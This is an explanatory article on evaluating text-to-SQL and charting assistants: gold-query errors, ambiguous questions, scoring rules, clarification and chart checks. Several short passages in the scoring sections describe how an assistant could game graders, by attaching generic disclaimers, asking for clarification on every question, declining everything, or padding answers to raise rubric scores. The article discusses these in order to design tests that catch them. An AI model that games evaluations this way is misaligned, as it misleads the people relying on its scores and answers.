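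Testing on invented data can also cause a correct query to be marked wrong. Suppose the gold query looks for "OWNER" and the generated query ignores capitalization. Both work on the real data, but if the invented data capitalizes the word differently, the gold query finds nobody and the generated query still finds the owner. A team that uses this method should give the model the exact values from the real database and discard any test database on which the gold query unexpectedly returns nothing.

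### What a counterexample proves

A counterexample proves that two queries aren't equivalent, but it doesn't show which one is right. Klopfenstein and colleagues inspected counterexamples for 50 of CSC-SQL's answers. The gold query was at fault in more than half of them, the generated query was the main problem in 26%, and the question was ambiguous in 10%.

CSC-SQL's accuracy fell by 13.5 points. If the sample is representative, the system's own mistakes account for only about 3.5 of those points, or roughly two to five given the sample size. The rest mostly reflects faults in BIRD's gold queries.

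One faulty gold query was meant to find the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. Its condition was `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. The annotator wanted to exclude both values, but SQL treats the text `'+-'` on its own as false, so the query excludes only `'-'`. On BIRD's data, it happened to return the same birthday as a query that excludes both. SpotIt revealed the difference with a single patient whose value was `'+-'`.

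On 36 questions, all ten systems wrote a query that differed from the gold query. Klopfenstein and colleagues found that the gold query was faulty in 31 of these, the question was ambiguous in three, and the systems were wrong in only two. As with ordinary test failures, when several assistants disagree with the gold query, that is a reason to check the gold query first.

Sometimes both queries are defensible. Another BIRD question is how many male patients "who underwent testing" in certain years were later diagnosed with Behcet disease and not admitted to hospital. One query counts examinations and the other counts patients, so they return different numbers if one of these patients had two examinations. The right number depends on whether the user wants to know the hospital's workload or how many people were affected.

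Randomly generated databases can also contain impossible data. Zhong and colleagues describe a table of basketball games with both teams' scores and a column that records whether team A won. A random database can include a game that team A lost despite scoring more points. A query that uses the scores and one that uses the column then return different results, although they would always agree on real games.

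When reviewing a counterexample, it is therefore best to first ask the data's owner whether such rows could occur. If they couldn't, the team adds the missing rule and repeats the search. If they could, the owner works out the right answer from the few rows in the counterexample, and the team corrects any query that returned a different answer. If the owner can't decide on one answer, the question needs clearer wording or more than one accepted result.

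### Adding test rows to a private database

A company can design small databases by hand and get much of the benefit without a solver. The assistant writes its query once, against the real database. The grading program then runs that query unchanged on each small database and compares its result with the gold query's result there.

A test database starts with a handful of rows that respect the schema. *SQLoom* (2026) automates a similar procedure. It samples the tables that the queries use and follows the links between them. Then it copies rows under new keys, changes values to match the limits in the queries' conditions, and adds rows that belong to an existing one, such as a second order for the same customer. It keeps a database only if the schema's rules still hold and the two queries return different results.

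For privacy, a team can invent the names and amounts. It should copy categories such as "North" or "cancelled" exactly, because the generated query will filter on them. These additions to the customer database cover the most common mistakes:

| Addition | Mistake that changes the result |
|---|---|
| A second order for Ana | Counting orders as customers |
| Dee, a customer who has never ordered | Counting Dee among those who ordered, or losing Dee from a list of all customers |
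| A second Ana in the North, with another customer number and an order | Counting names instead of customer numbers |
| An order with two items | Adding up order totals after joining the items |
| An order with a NULL amount | Counting orders with `COUNT(amount)` |
| Ana and Ben both at $150, the highest total | Returning only one of the top customers |
| A region whose only order is exactly $40 | Including $40 in "over $40" |
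| An order at 3 p.m. on the quarter's last day, and one at midnight as the next quarter begins | Cutting off the last day, or including the next quarter |
| A customer whose only order is cancelled | Forgetting to exclude cancelled orders |

Not every addition suits every company. For example, if the order system requires an amount for every order, adding a NULL amount only causes irrelevant failures.

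Several small databases with one or two additions each are safer than a single large one with all of them, because mistakes can cancel out when the additions are combined. Suppose a query counts rows instead of customers and also leaves out orders from the last afternoon of the quarter. If Ana has two orders and Ben's only order is from that afternoon, the query counts Ana twice and misses Ben, so it returns the correct total of 2 for the North. It would wrongly return 3 in a database with only Ana's extra order, and 1 in a database with only Ben's late order.

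Before using the databases, the author should work out each answer by hand and check that the gold query returns it. This takes minutes with five or ten rows. If a question asks about "last quarter", a query that uses today's date will miss rows with fixed dates once the current quarter ends. To prevent this, the program can either set the date for the test or shift the dates in the data.

The author should also test the additions by breaking the gold query on purpose, which is the idea behind Zhong and colleagues' variants. A few broken queries are enough for a small test. The author can remove a `DISTINCT`, change `>` to `>=`, swap the join type or delete a filter, then run each broken query on all the databases. If its results still match the gold query's on every database, either the change didn't alter the query's meaning or the databases lack a row that would reveal the difference.

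A generated query passes only if it matches on all the small databases and on the frozen copy of the real data. The real data are still necessary because they contain misspellings and other oddities that nobody thought to add to the small databases. The team should report the score on the real data and the score across all the databases separately, because an assistant that gets 90% on the real data and 80% across all the databases has a different problem from one that gets 80% on both.

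Automatic tools save work when a test has hundreds of questions, and the code for SpotIt+ and ParSEval is public. To limit computing time while training their model, Zhu and colleagues ran VeriEQL only on answers that already matched the gold result, with at most two rows per table and 30 seconds per check. The published tests mostly used queries written for SQLite, so a company with another database product should first check how many of its own queries a tool supports. It should record unsupported queries and time-outs as unchecked, not as passes, and keep every realistic counterexample for testing later versions of the assistant.

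## Questions with more than one correct answer

Suppose someone asks for "average order value by region". In the small customer database, the North has three orders: Ana's for $100 and $50, and Ben's for $150. If the query averages the three orders directly, the North's average is $100. If it first averages each customer's orders, Ana's average is $75 and Ben's is $150, so the North's average is $112.50. The South has only one order, so its average is $60 either way.

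```sql
-- Every order counts once
SELECT region, AVG(amount)
FROM customers JOIN orders ON orders.customer = customers.customer
GROUP BY region;

-- Every customer counts once
SELECT region, AVG(customer_average)
FROM (SELECT region, customers.customer, AVG(amount) AS customer_average
      FROM customers JOIN orders ON orders.customer = customers.customer
      GROUP BY region, customers.customer) AS averages
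GROUP BY region;
```

Someone estimating revenue from the next hundred orders needs the first number, and someone comparing customers may want the second. A test with a single gold query marks one of these answers wrong, although the question allows both.

The test's author can avoid this problem by wording each question so that it has only one correct answer. That makes the score more reliable, but a test with only such questions doesn't measure how the assistant handles the vaguer ones that people type.

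The choice between these two averages has mattered outside business too. An influential study reported that the economies of countries with high public debt shrank by an average of 0.1% a year. It averaged growth within each country first, so a country's single high-debt year counted as much as another country's long run of them. When every year was counted equally and the data were corrected, average growth was 2.2%. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) use this case in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* to explain why an assistant should mention such choices.

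### Where the extra answers come from

*ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026) formally defines ambiguous and unanswerable questions. Let f(q, D, K) be the set of non-equivalent queries that correctly answer question q on database D, given supplied knowledge K. The question is ambiguous if the set contains at least two queries, and unanswerable if it contains none. Because K is part of the definition, a semantic layer can make an ambiguous question clear. If the layer defines average order value as revenue divided by the number of orders, an answer of $112.50 is wrong.

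Questions can have several correct answers for at least five reasons:

| Source | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Show $150 wellness programs and day spas" | 2 rows if the price applies to both, 6 if only to the programs |
| Schema | Schools "in Riverside" | 6 rows by district, 60 by county, 7 by city |
| Calculation | How many accounts in North Bohemia made a transaction with bank AB? | 2,260 counting joined rows, 55 counting each account once |
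| Output columns | "List customers" | Customer numbers, names or both |
| Open-ended request | "Sales trends" | By week or by month, with various columns |

*AMBROSIA* (Saparina and Lapata, 2024), the best-known test of ambiguous wording, contains 1,277 ambiguous questions on 846 generated databases. For example, "What activities does each gym offer?" can mean a list for each gym or only the activities that all the gyms have in common. In other questions, it's unclear which words a phrase belongs to, as with the $150 above, or whether "bank" means the whole bank or a branch.

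*Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity* (Bhaskar, Tomar and colleagues, 2023) introduces AmbiQT, a benchmark of over 3,000 questions that each have two correct queries because the schema is ambiguous. The researchers created the ambiguity by changing Spider's databases. They replaced a column or table with two that have synonymous names, moved a column so that it was unclear whether a join was necessary, or added a table of precomputed totals. Saparina and Lapata object that such duplicates make the databases unrealistic. Real companies do have near-duplicate tables, but usually only one is the right one to use.

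Another limitation of both benchmarks, as *ARCS* (2026) points out, is that each question has only one ambiguous point, with two or three readings. Real questions can have several ambiguous points. If "average order value by region last quarter" leaves open how to weight the orders, whether to include cancelled ones and which kind of quarter to use, it has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 readings. Writing a gold query for each reading soon becomes impractical, so it makes sense to settle all but one of the choices in the question's wording.

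Ambiguity in a question is hardest for a user to notice when it affects the calculation. A user can easily see that a list has names but no customer numbers, but $100 and $112.50 look equally plausible.

### Three requests that differ in one choice

Xu, Lin and Ma developed a method called SpecBridge to test how models handle open choices in the calculation. For each choice, they write three requests that are otherwise the same. For the average order value, these could be:

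- **Reading A:** "Average order value by region, counting every order once"
- **Reading B:** "Average order value by region, averaging each customer's orders first and then the customers"
- **Open:** "Average order value by region"

If a model answers a specific request incorrectly, it failed to compute that reading. If it answers both specific requests correctly but returns only one reading for the open request, it failed to report a reading it could compute. Mentioning the choice in response to a specific request is a false alarm.

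Xu, Lin and Ma looked for choices that real questions leave open. They searched for benchmark questions that a model answered incorrectly as worded but correctly when given an exact description of the gold query. They then had Claude Opus 5.5 write sets of three requests on 12 databases from Spider, BIRD and LiveSQLBench. Software and two reviewer models checked the sets, and 307 passed. Two of the researchers reviewed these without seeing any test results and kept 232 in which a reasonable analyst could mean either reading. The final 204 sets cover only types of choice on which the benchmarks' gold queries differ, such as how to treat ties, whether to count rows or distinct items, and what to do with missing values.

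The tested models were Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The prompt explicitly asked them for SQL, any important assumption that the request didn't settle, and SQL for other supported readings of the request.

The models answered 80–98% of the specific requests correctly. But even when a model got both specific requests in a set right, it often returned only one reading for the open request. Sonnet returned both readings in 58% of these sets, GPT-6 Sol in 48%, Haiku in 31% and GPT-6 Luna in 15%. Across all 204 sets, the models mentioned the choice between readings in 38–70% of their answers. They could compute 72–94% of the readings they had missed when asked for them directly.

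The results also depended on the type of choice. Sonnet returned both readings in 68% of the sets about how to average, 43% of those about what to count, and only one of 22 sets about ties. A tie is easy to overlook because nothing in "the ten largest customers" suggests that two customers might share tenth place.

Generating more answers didn't help much. Five SQL-only attempts by the same model contained both readings in at most 14 of 55 randomly chosen sets, while a single Sonnet answer with an explanation contained both in 34. Asking an assistant the same question several times is therefore a poor way to find out whether the question has more than one correct answer.

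The main result seems solid. Without the researchers' selection of sets, the range was 11–48% instead of 15–58%, so the result doesn't depend on their judgment of what is ambiguous. Claude models wrote the requests, but when GPT-6 Sol rewrote 60 of the open ones, no model's results changed significantly. The percentages don't show how often users would run into the problem, though, because every open request was ambiguous by design.

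### How a single gold query affects the score

Xu, Lin and Ma found 664 questions in BIRD's development set for which they could change the gold query to fit another valid reading of the question. The change altered the answer to 156 of them, about a tenth of the development set.

They then asked the four models 137 questions whose answers depend on how the query handles ties, counts or joins, and confirmed that 79 of them had two valid readings. Of the models' 316 answers to these 79 questions, only 80 (25%) matched BIRD's gold query, but another 99 matched the other reading, so accepting either raised accuracy to 57%. On 17 questions, all four models chose the other reading. For example, the gold answer to "Who is the tallest superhero?" is one hero, although two are tied.

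Some of the 79 gold queries look wrong. One question asks how many people with a normal level of a certain enzyme are male. The gold query counts 1,924 lab records, while counting patients gives 45. Hardly anyone asking that question would want the number of lab records. The rise from 25% to 57% therefore reflects annotation errors as well as choices the questions leave open.

The 79 questions also make up only about 5% of the development set. Accepting both readings of these questions would raise a model's score on the whole set by less than two percentage points, which is still enough to change the ranking of systems with similar scores.

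The interpretation a benchmark accepts depends partly on who wrote its gold queries. When a question asks for the highest or lowest item, the gold queries written by BIRD's and Spider's own teams return a single row in over 90% of cases. Spider also includes questions from two older datasets, Geo and Restaurants, where only 21 of 247 gold queries return a single row. A model that always returns one row will do well on the first group and badly on the second, even if its SQL ability is the same on both.

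### Ways to score an open question

The choice of scoring rule determines which behavior a team rewards. Suppose the user who asks for average order value means the average over customers, $112.50 for the North. Four responses would score as follows:

| Response | Any accepted reading | Every reading | Assumption stated | Final answer of the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100, without comment | pass | fail | fail | fail |
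| $112.50, with an explanation of the average | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Both numbers, each explained | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Asks which average, then returns $112.50 | fail (no query at first) | fail | fail | pass |

**Accepting any listed reading** is the simplest rule. The toolkit by Hassanzadeh and colleagues runs all the gold queries for a question and keeps the best score. This avoids penalizing a defensible answer, but an assistant can get full marks without mentioning that the question has more than one reading. It can answer $100 on Monday and $112.50 on Tuesday and pass both times. A long list of gold queries also makes a wrong query more likely to match one by coincidence. Adding the two specific requests as clear questions catches an assistant that always computes the same average, because it will fail one of them.

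**Requiring every reading** of an ambiguous question is stricter. For AmbiQT, Bhaskar and colleagues checked whether a model's top five queries included at least one of the two correct ones, and whether they included both. When it was unclear whether a question needed a join, the 2023 version of ChatGPT found at least one in 77.8% of cases and both in 15.6%. For AMBROSIA, Saparina and Lapata measured recall, the share of correct readings that the model returns, and precision, the share of returned queries that are correct. The best model they tested in 2024, Llama 3 70B, had a recall of 31% on ambiguous questions and found every reading for only 1.9% of them. Newer models do much better. In Xu, Lin and Ma's tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 with a simple prompt found every reading for 26 of 90 ambiguous AMBROSIA questions (29%).

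A model can improve its recall by returning more queries. *Probing Ambiguity* (Yin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called IntentRL that always writes five. It found every reading for 82.3% of the questions in AMBROSIA's test set, which includes clear questions, but on 76.4% of the questions it returned more distinct results than there were correct answers. The paper's own system found every reading for 75.8% and returned extra results on 33.0%. Measuring precision on clear questions is a good way to catch this problem. If a question has one right answer and the model returns five different answers, its precision is at most 20%.

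**Requiring the assumption to be stated** rewards an assistant for answering one reading of the question and explaining which one it chose. An assistant could game this by putting a standard disclaimer, such as "results may depend on how averages are calculated", under every answer. To prevent this, the grader should require the explanation to name the actual choice and match the SQL, and should count a false alarm when the explanation presents a settled choice as open. Xu, Lin and Ma used a model judge for this. When a model described its reading, the description matched the SQL in 99–100% of cases, and no model raised a settled choice more than once in 204 sets. Current models are therefore reliable when they explain a choice, but they often omit the explanation.

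**Grading the whole conversation** gives an assistant credit for asking. Sullutrone and colleagues built a benchmark for this, ABISS, which uses simulated users. Each ambiguous question comes with two users who mean different things by it, so a fixed answer can normally satisfy only one of them. The assistant can ask up to three clarifying questions. Three language models vote on whether each one is relevant, and the user supplies the missing information only if it is. The user refuses to reveal the gold query.

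On the version of ABISS built from BIRD's databases, ten models averaged 20.3% accuracy on ambiguous questions when they couldn't ask the user to clarify, 64.6% when they could, and 72.4% when they knew the user's meaning from the start. In these runs, the models were also told what kind of problem the question had. When they had to work that out themselves, accuracy with clarification allowed fell to 53.7%. They mistook about half of the ambiguous questions for clear ones, and asked for clarification in only 15% of those conversations. After a relevant reply, their accuracy was within three percentage points of their accuracy when they knew the meaning in advance, so the main difficulty was recognizing the need to ask.

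Nine of the ten models were open-weight, and experts judged only 83.1% of a sample of the gold queries correct, so the absolute scores are rough. Comparisons between the conditions are more reliable because they all used the same questions.

An assistant can do well on ambiguous questions by asking for clarification every time. To detect this, a test also needs to include clear questions and count how often the assistant asks for clarification on them. *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (2025) includes ordinary questions from the Spider benchmark for the same reason, and most of these need no clarification.

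### Open-ended requests and rubrics

A request for "sales trends" has too many reasonable answers to list, so graders can use a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. *Schema-Free Text-to-SQL* (Akgül, Kapahi and Muppidi, 2026) used one for 209 questions from BEAVER, the benchmark drawn from private data warehouses. A model scored the queries on criteria that included whether they ran, used real columns, filtered and joined correctly, and returned the requested data.

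| | 95 open-ended questions | 114 clear questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the generated SQL | 9.00 | 7.55 |
| Average score of the gold SQL | 8.85 | 8.50 |
| Judge preferred the generated SQL | 28.4% | 26.3% |
| Judge preferred the gold SQL | 61.1% | 64.9% |

Akgül and colleagues conclude from the scores that the generated SQL is at least as good as the human-written SQL on open-ended questions. But in the direct comparisons in the same table, the gold query won more than twice as often as the generated one. The 0.15-point difference in scores is small, and a rubric on which nearly everything scores about 9 may not separate good answers from very good ones. The result does support the weaker claim that many generated queries were reasonable even though they differed from the gold query.

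The judge's choice matched the human experts' choice in 83% of the cases where the experts had a clear preference. But that check compared two AI systems on 35 questions at Amazon, so it doesn't show how well the judge compares generated SQL with human-written SQL.

An assistant can raise its rubric score by adding unnecessary columns and breakdowns, or by answering an easy version of the question. The rubric should therefore describe what a useful answer must contain. For "sales trends", it could require a stated period, a consistent time interval and a correct sales figure for each interval, and deduct points for irrelevant material. The team should also test the rubric on clear questions with known right and wrong answers. If a wrong answer to a clear question gets 8 out of 10, a high score on an open-ended question is weak evidence that the answer is good.

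### Questions that no query can answer

Some questions have no correct query. Sullutrone and colleagues give the examples of a user asking about administrative staff when a university database has no table for them, or asking for letter grades when the database has only numeric grades and no conversion rule. The assistant should explain what is missing. On ABISS's BIRD databases, the ten models gave an acceptable explanation for 82.4% of such questions on average. That figure may be slightly too high, because the model judges accepted some explanations that human reviewers rejected.

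Models notice a missing column more easily than a missing value. For *Query Carefully* (2025), Saxer, Aigner and colleagues wrote 80 questions about a cancer research database, ten in each of eight categories, all of which a model should decline to answer. Llama 3.3 70B declined close to 80% of them when its prompt included examples of both answerable and unanswerable questions. It recognized almost all the questions about missing columns, but only half of those about missing values, such as one about genes in "Martian cancer tissues". The prompt contained only the schema and example questions, so the model couldn't check which tissues the database covers. An assistant that can look up stored values should do better.

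The model did worst when several columns could fit the question, as in "What is the score for EGFR in lung cancer?" It identified the ambiguity in only three of these ten questions. With so few questions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 60%, but the result agrees with evidence from ABISS that models often fail to identify ambiguity.

An assistant that declines every question would score 100% on a set of unanswerable ones, so the test also has to include similar questions that the database can answer. For example, if the database has no cost data, the test's author can pair each question about profit with one about revenue. An assistant may also decline an answerable question because it isn't confident in its query, which calls for a separate test.

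### Asking, choosing one reading or answering them all

The best behavior for users depends partly on how much of their time it takes. Suppose 20 of 100 requests each have two equally likely readings. An assistant that asks about exactly those 20 adds 20 extra turns. If it answers one reading and says which one it chose, about ten users will have to ask for the other. If it answers both readings, no one has to reply.

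Xu, Lin and Ma tested the last option with a method called Decide-Then-Answer. A model first lists the possible readings and writes each one out as a complete request. If there is only one, the model answers it. Otherwise, it answers up to four readings in separate calls, runs the queries and shows identical results only once. For the South's average order value, the user would see just $60.

They compared this with returning a single answer, using Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol:

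| | Single answer | Decide-Then-Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AMBROSIA questions with every reading found (of 90) | 8–9 | 32–37 |
| SpecBridge open requests with every reading found (of 111) | 0 | 62–78 |
| Share of returned queries that were correct, specific SpecBridge requests | 82.9–98.2% | 93.7–96.1% |
| Model calls per request, both datasets | 1 | 2.5–3.1 |

The zero is expected because a single answer can't contain both readings. The method added readings without a significant loss of precision on clear requests, which is the more useful result.

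In simulated conversations on AMBROSIA where 20 of every 100 requests were ambiguous, Decide-Then-Answer needed 35.0 fewer user turns per 100 requests than asking a clarifying question, and 14.9 fewer than giving a single answer. The 35-turn difference means that at least 15 of the clarifying questions per 100 requests were about clear requests. An assistant that was better at deciding when to ask would reduce that difference. The simulated users also always recognized the interpretation they meant. Real users have to read and compare several answers, which takes time that a count of turns doesn't include, and some may not understand how the answers differ.

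When a question has only two or three possible readings, the assistant can run them all before asking the user which one they meant. Yin and colleagues' system does this and shows the user how the results differ, for example two spas under one reading and six entries under the other. If the results are the same, it doesn't ask. Asking first is better when the assistant can't list the readings, since "my department" could mean any department and "recent" could mean any number of days. It can also make sense when a query is slow or expensive, or when the result goes straight into another program.

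The company should record frequent choices, such as how to define average order value, in its semantic layer. Less predictable choices, such as how to treat a tie, will remain open.

The main products leave much of this to the people who set them up. Databricks advises them to tell Genie exactly when to ask for clarification, which missing details should trigger the question and what to ask. In its example, Genie must ask for clarification when a user requests a breakdown of sales performance without giving a time range, sales channel or measure. According to a Databricks overview, Genie can also ask when it can't generate an answer, but that won't help with average order value, because Genie can easily generate an answer to that question. Written rules may not always work either. On the company's forum, a Databricks employee with the username Ashwin_DSA acknowledges that problems can occur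 when the rules for asking exist only as plain text. A team should test each rule with several questions that should trigger it and several similar ones that shouldn't.

The sample reply in Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst* documentation starts with "We interpreted your question as ..." and gives a single query for that one reading. The assistant can also reply with suggestions, a content type listed in Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst REST API*. According to Xu, Lin and Ma, it uses these to offer alternatives when it classifies a question as ambiguous. They also say that Microsoft's Fabric data agent relies on instructions written by the agent's authors, and that none of the three products they compared returns every reading by default. They tested imitations of the products' behavior based on the documentation, so their comparison doesn't measure how well the products themselves work.

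Snowflake also states that Cortex Analyst doesn't handle broad requests such as "What trends do you observe?" A company that uses it should include such requests in the test to see whether the assistant declines or presents a narrow answer as complete.

The assistant can still make a mistake after the user has chosen a reading. Snowflake's assistant rewrites each follow-up as a complete question, so "What about North America?" becomes a question about revenue growth there. Xu, Lin and Ma tested two general ways of rewriting a request after the user's choice, though not Snowflake's. Keeping the original request and adding the choice as one sentence gave the right result for 80.7% of the readings, while the two rewriting methods scored 8.5 and 10.5 percentage points lower. The rewritten request usually kept the user's choice but lost something else, such as a formula, a column or a join. The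 test should therefore compare the final query with the gold query for the complete request. If someone asks for average order value by region last quarter and then chooses the average over customers, the final query still has to include the quarter.

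## Checking the chart

An assistant can run a correct query and still draw a wrong or misleading chart from the result. In the small customer database, the orders total $300 in the North and $60 in the South. If a user asks for a chart of sales by region, the assistant could swap the two labels, plot the average order instead of the total, or choose an axis that exaggerates the difference. Comparing result sets does not catch these mistakes, because they happen after the query returns the right numbers.

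The chart therefore needs its own checks, and it saves work to run them in this order:

1. The chart renders, meaning that the code runs and produces an image.
2. The plotted values equal the result set.
3. The chart type, axes, grouping and sorting fit the request.
4. People can read the chart.
5. The chart doesn't mislead.

### How a chart with correct labels can mislead

People compare bars by their length. If the axis starts at $50 instead of zero, the first $50 of each bar is missing:

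| Axis starts at | Length of North's bar | Length of South's bar | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 300 | 60 | 5 to 1 |
| $50 | 250 | 10 | 25 to 1 |

For an axis that starts at b, the ratio is (300 − b) / (60 − b), which grows without limit as b approaches 60. Every label on the second chart is correct, and the chart can pass the first four checks. Readers can still get $300 and $60 from the axis, but anyone who only glances at the bars will think the North sells 25 times as much as the South.

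A line chart shows values by position instead of length, so its axis can reasonably start above zero. If an exchange rate moves between 1.08 and 1.12, an axis starting at zero would make the line look almost flat. A rule that all axes must start at zero would reject many good line charts.

*The Perils of Chart Deception* (2025) lists two other ways to manipulate an axis. An inverted axis runs upside down, so a rising line means falling sales. A dual axis puts two scales on one chart, such as dollars on the left and customers on the right. Whoever picks the scales can make the two lines cross almost anywhere.

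### Reading the values out of a chart

A language model usually draws a chart by writing a short program, often in Python, or a chart specification, which is a structured description of the chart type, the column on each axis and any calculations. To check that the chart renders, a grading program runs the code in an isolated environment and confirms that it produces an image. Models sometimes call functions that don't exist, or print the data instead of plotting it.

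The simplest way to check a chart's content is to compare the generated specification with a reference specification. This works for single settings such as the chart type, but different specifications can produce the same chart, just as different SQL queries can return the same result. Two specifications can also have the same chart type but plot different numbers.

*Visualization Generation with Large Language Models* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested six small open models on nvBench, a benchmark that pairs about 25,750 requests with 7,247 charts. Depending on the prompting method, the models chose the right chart type in 95–96% of cases, but only 5–37% of their specifications produced a chart with exactly the right data. Many specifications didn't render, and only about half of those that did had the right data. The models have 7 to 9 billion parameters and are much weaker than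 those in current products, and some of nvBench's reference charts are wrong. Even so, the right chart type is clearly weak evidence that a chart is correct.

To compare the data, Wang and colleagues used charts in SVG, an image format that stores shapes and text as code instead of pixels. A program can find each bar in the file, measure its height and use the axis to convert that height into a value. If the axis runs from $0 to $300 over 600 units, a bar 120 units high represents $60. A program can also replace the charting library's functions with versions that record the values they receive, as Nguyen, Elton and colleagues did in *VisCodeBench* (2026).

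The team must also decide what to compare the plotted values with. Comparing them with a reference chart tests the query and the drawing together, so a failure doesn't show which one is wrong. Comparing them with the assistant's own result set tests only the drawing, which is usually more useful because the query already has its own test.

Some charting libraries do their own calculations, which the check has to account for. Suppose the query correctly returns one row per order, and the assistant uses Seaborn, a popular Python library, to draw one bar per region. Seaborn plots averages by default, not totals, so the bars show $100 for the North and $60 for the South. To catch this, the grading program has to add up the orders itself and compare the bars with the correct totals, $300 and $60.

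Nguyen and colleagues object that exact comparisons are often too strict, because one misplaced point fails the whole chart. Their measure gives partial credit for similar data, which makes sense for tracking progress on complicated scientific charts. But an assistant that only has to plot an existing result set should get every value right, apart from rounding, because a manager may act on one wrong bar in a sales chart.

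### VisEval's three kinds of checks

In *VisEval*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) combined several of these checks in one program. They took their test requests from nvBench but found many faulty ones, such as a request for a pie chart of students' ages, which aren't parts of a whole. After three rounds of filtering and correction, they kept 2,524 requests for 1,150 different charts. They also removed requests that all four of their test models could handle, so the scores are lower than they would be on a normal mix of requests.

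**Validity** means that the code runs and contains a command that displays a chart.

**Legality** means that the chart fits the request. The program reads the chart type, data and sort order from the SVG file and compares them with the reference. It accepts more than one chart when the request allows it. For example, if someone asks for the number of teachers by rank and gender, either rank or gender can go on the horizontal axis. The program checks the sort order separately from the data, because ties allow several correct orders.

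The **readability** check has three parts. The program opens the chart in a simulated browser and checks whether any text overlaps or runs off the edge. GPT-4V, an early model that could read images, checks the scale and axis markings for problems such as years written with decimals. It then rates the whole chart from 1 to 5.

The best model in the test, GPT-4, passed the validity and legality checks on 75.3% of requests when it used the charting library Matplotlib. Its charts failed the individual checks at these rates:

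| Problem | Share of GPT-4's charts |
|---|---|
| Code doesn't run | 3.3% |
| Wrong chart type | 2.0% |
| Wrong data | 11.0% |
| Wrong sort order | 9.6% |
| Text overlaps or runs off the edge | 12.0% |
| Unsuitable scale or axis markings | 26.3% |

GPT-4 is long out of date, so current products will have different rates, but its results with a second charting library are still useful. When it had to use Seaborn instead of Matplotlib, its pass rate dropped to 58.7%, mainly because a quarter of its programs no longer ran. A team that changes its charting library should therefore repeat the whole chart test.

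Average readability scores are comparable only if they cover the same requests. In VisEval, CodeLlama-7B, the weakest model, averaged 3.87 for readability, while GPT-4 averaged 3.80. But VisEval rates readability only for charts that pass the other checks, and CodeLlama passed just 28% of the time, mostly on easier requests. On the 415 charts where both models passed, GPT-4 averaged 4.04 and CodeLlama 3.92.

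VisEval can also mark a good chart as wrong. For example, its program can't read charts with two vertical axes, so it counts them as wrong unless a person overrules it.

### Requests with several valid charts

"Show sales by month" doesn't specify a line or a bar chart, and either would be correct. *NVBENCH 2.0* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for such requests, with 7,878 requests and 24,076 valid charts, about three per request. For example, "Show the gross trend of comedy and action movies by year" has four valid charts, because the table has separate columns for local and worldwide gross, and the trend in either can be shown as a line or a bar chart.

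Luo and colleagues started with a finished chart from the original nvBench and made some of its settings ambiguous, for instance by allowing either gross column. A solver listed every combination of settings that obeys a set of design rules, such as grouping dates into intervals. A language model then wrote a request that fits all the listed charts, and the wording was checked with another prompt.

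A tested model can return up to five charts per request. The benchmark measures precision and recall against the list, as AMBROSIA does for SQL, and combines them into the F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Suppose the list for the movie request has four charts and a model returns only the two that use worldwide gross. Its precision is 100%, recall 50% and F1 score 67%.

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had a precision of 95.5% and a recall of 46.8%, so nearly all the charts it drew were valid, but it found less than half of the valid charts. A smaller model that Luo and colleagues trained on the benchmark reached an F1 score of 80.9%, compared with 59.0% for GPT-4o. Some of that gain probably comes from learning which variants the benchmark's rules list.

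Low recall matters less for a product that shows only one chart, because GPT-4o's first chart was on the list 97% of the time. In 88% of the requests, at least part of the ambiguity is about which column to assign to an axis, color or size, and leaving out one of these variants rarely harms the user. Only 12% of the requests are ambiguous about which data to use, such as local or worldwide gross. Overlooking that choice can give the user the wrong number, so a company's own test should score it separately from design choices.

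### Requiring a right answer and a good chart

People often ask for a chart because they want to know something, so the test can also require a correct answer in words. Rahman, Laskar and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Vis*, wrote a benchmark of 1,985 questions, each with a data table, a short reference answer and a reference chart. An attempt passes only if it meets all four conditions:

- The code runs.
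- The answer matches the reference.
- The chart scores at least 3.5 out of 5 for readability.
- The chart scores at least 3.5 out of 5 for correctness.

GPT-4o graded the answers and charts, and was also tested. Its answer matched the reference in 42% of cases, but it passed in 26%, so more than a third of its right answers came with code that failed or a chart that scored too low.

Rahman and colleagues then added a review loop. GPT-4o wrote an answer and the code for a chart, a second call to GPT-4o criticized both, and the model revised them once. This raised the pass rate from 26% to 42% and the share of matching answers from 42% to 53%. Showing the reviewer the image as well seems to improve the drawing more than the analysis. With the image, the average correctness score of the charts rose from 4.02 to 4.23, but only 46% of the answers matched and the pass rate was 41%.

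GPT-4o wrote, reviewed and graded the charts, so some of the gain may come from fitting them to its own grading tendencies. Rahman and colleagues compared its grades with human grades, but only for attempts without the loop. The improvement in matching answers is more convincing because each answer had a fixed reference.

*Aligning Text, Code, and Vision* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model for the same benchmark. Training raised the model's average correctness score from 2.94 to 4.03. GPT-4o scored 3.30 but had a similar pass rate, so a higher average score for charts doesn't necessarily mean that more attempts pass.

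### Where newer systems stand

VisCodeBench, published in November 2026, has 2,672 requests based on course assignments, scientific papers and charts from the website Our World in Data. Nguyen and colleagues tested the coding agents Claude Code and Codex and an older charting system, LIDA, with various models. These are some of the results for the charts from Our World in Data:

| System and model | Charts completed | Data similarity (0 to 1) | Correctness (of 100) | Readability (of 5) |
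|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 100% | 0.69 | 78.8 | 4.76 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 100% | 0.68 | 73.7 | 4.74 |
| LIDA, GPT-5 | 79% | 0.52 | 54.4 | 4.60 |
| Codex, GPT-OSS-20B | 60% | 0.37 | 38.7 | 4.66 |

The stronger systems rarely fail to render a chart, and readability no longer distinguishes good systems from bad ones. GPT-OSS-20B, a small model, failed to produce 40% of the charts, but those it produced were nearly as readable as the best system's. LIDA and Codex scored very differently even though both used GPT-5, so the software around the model matters for charts as it does for SQL.

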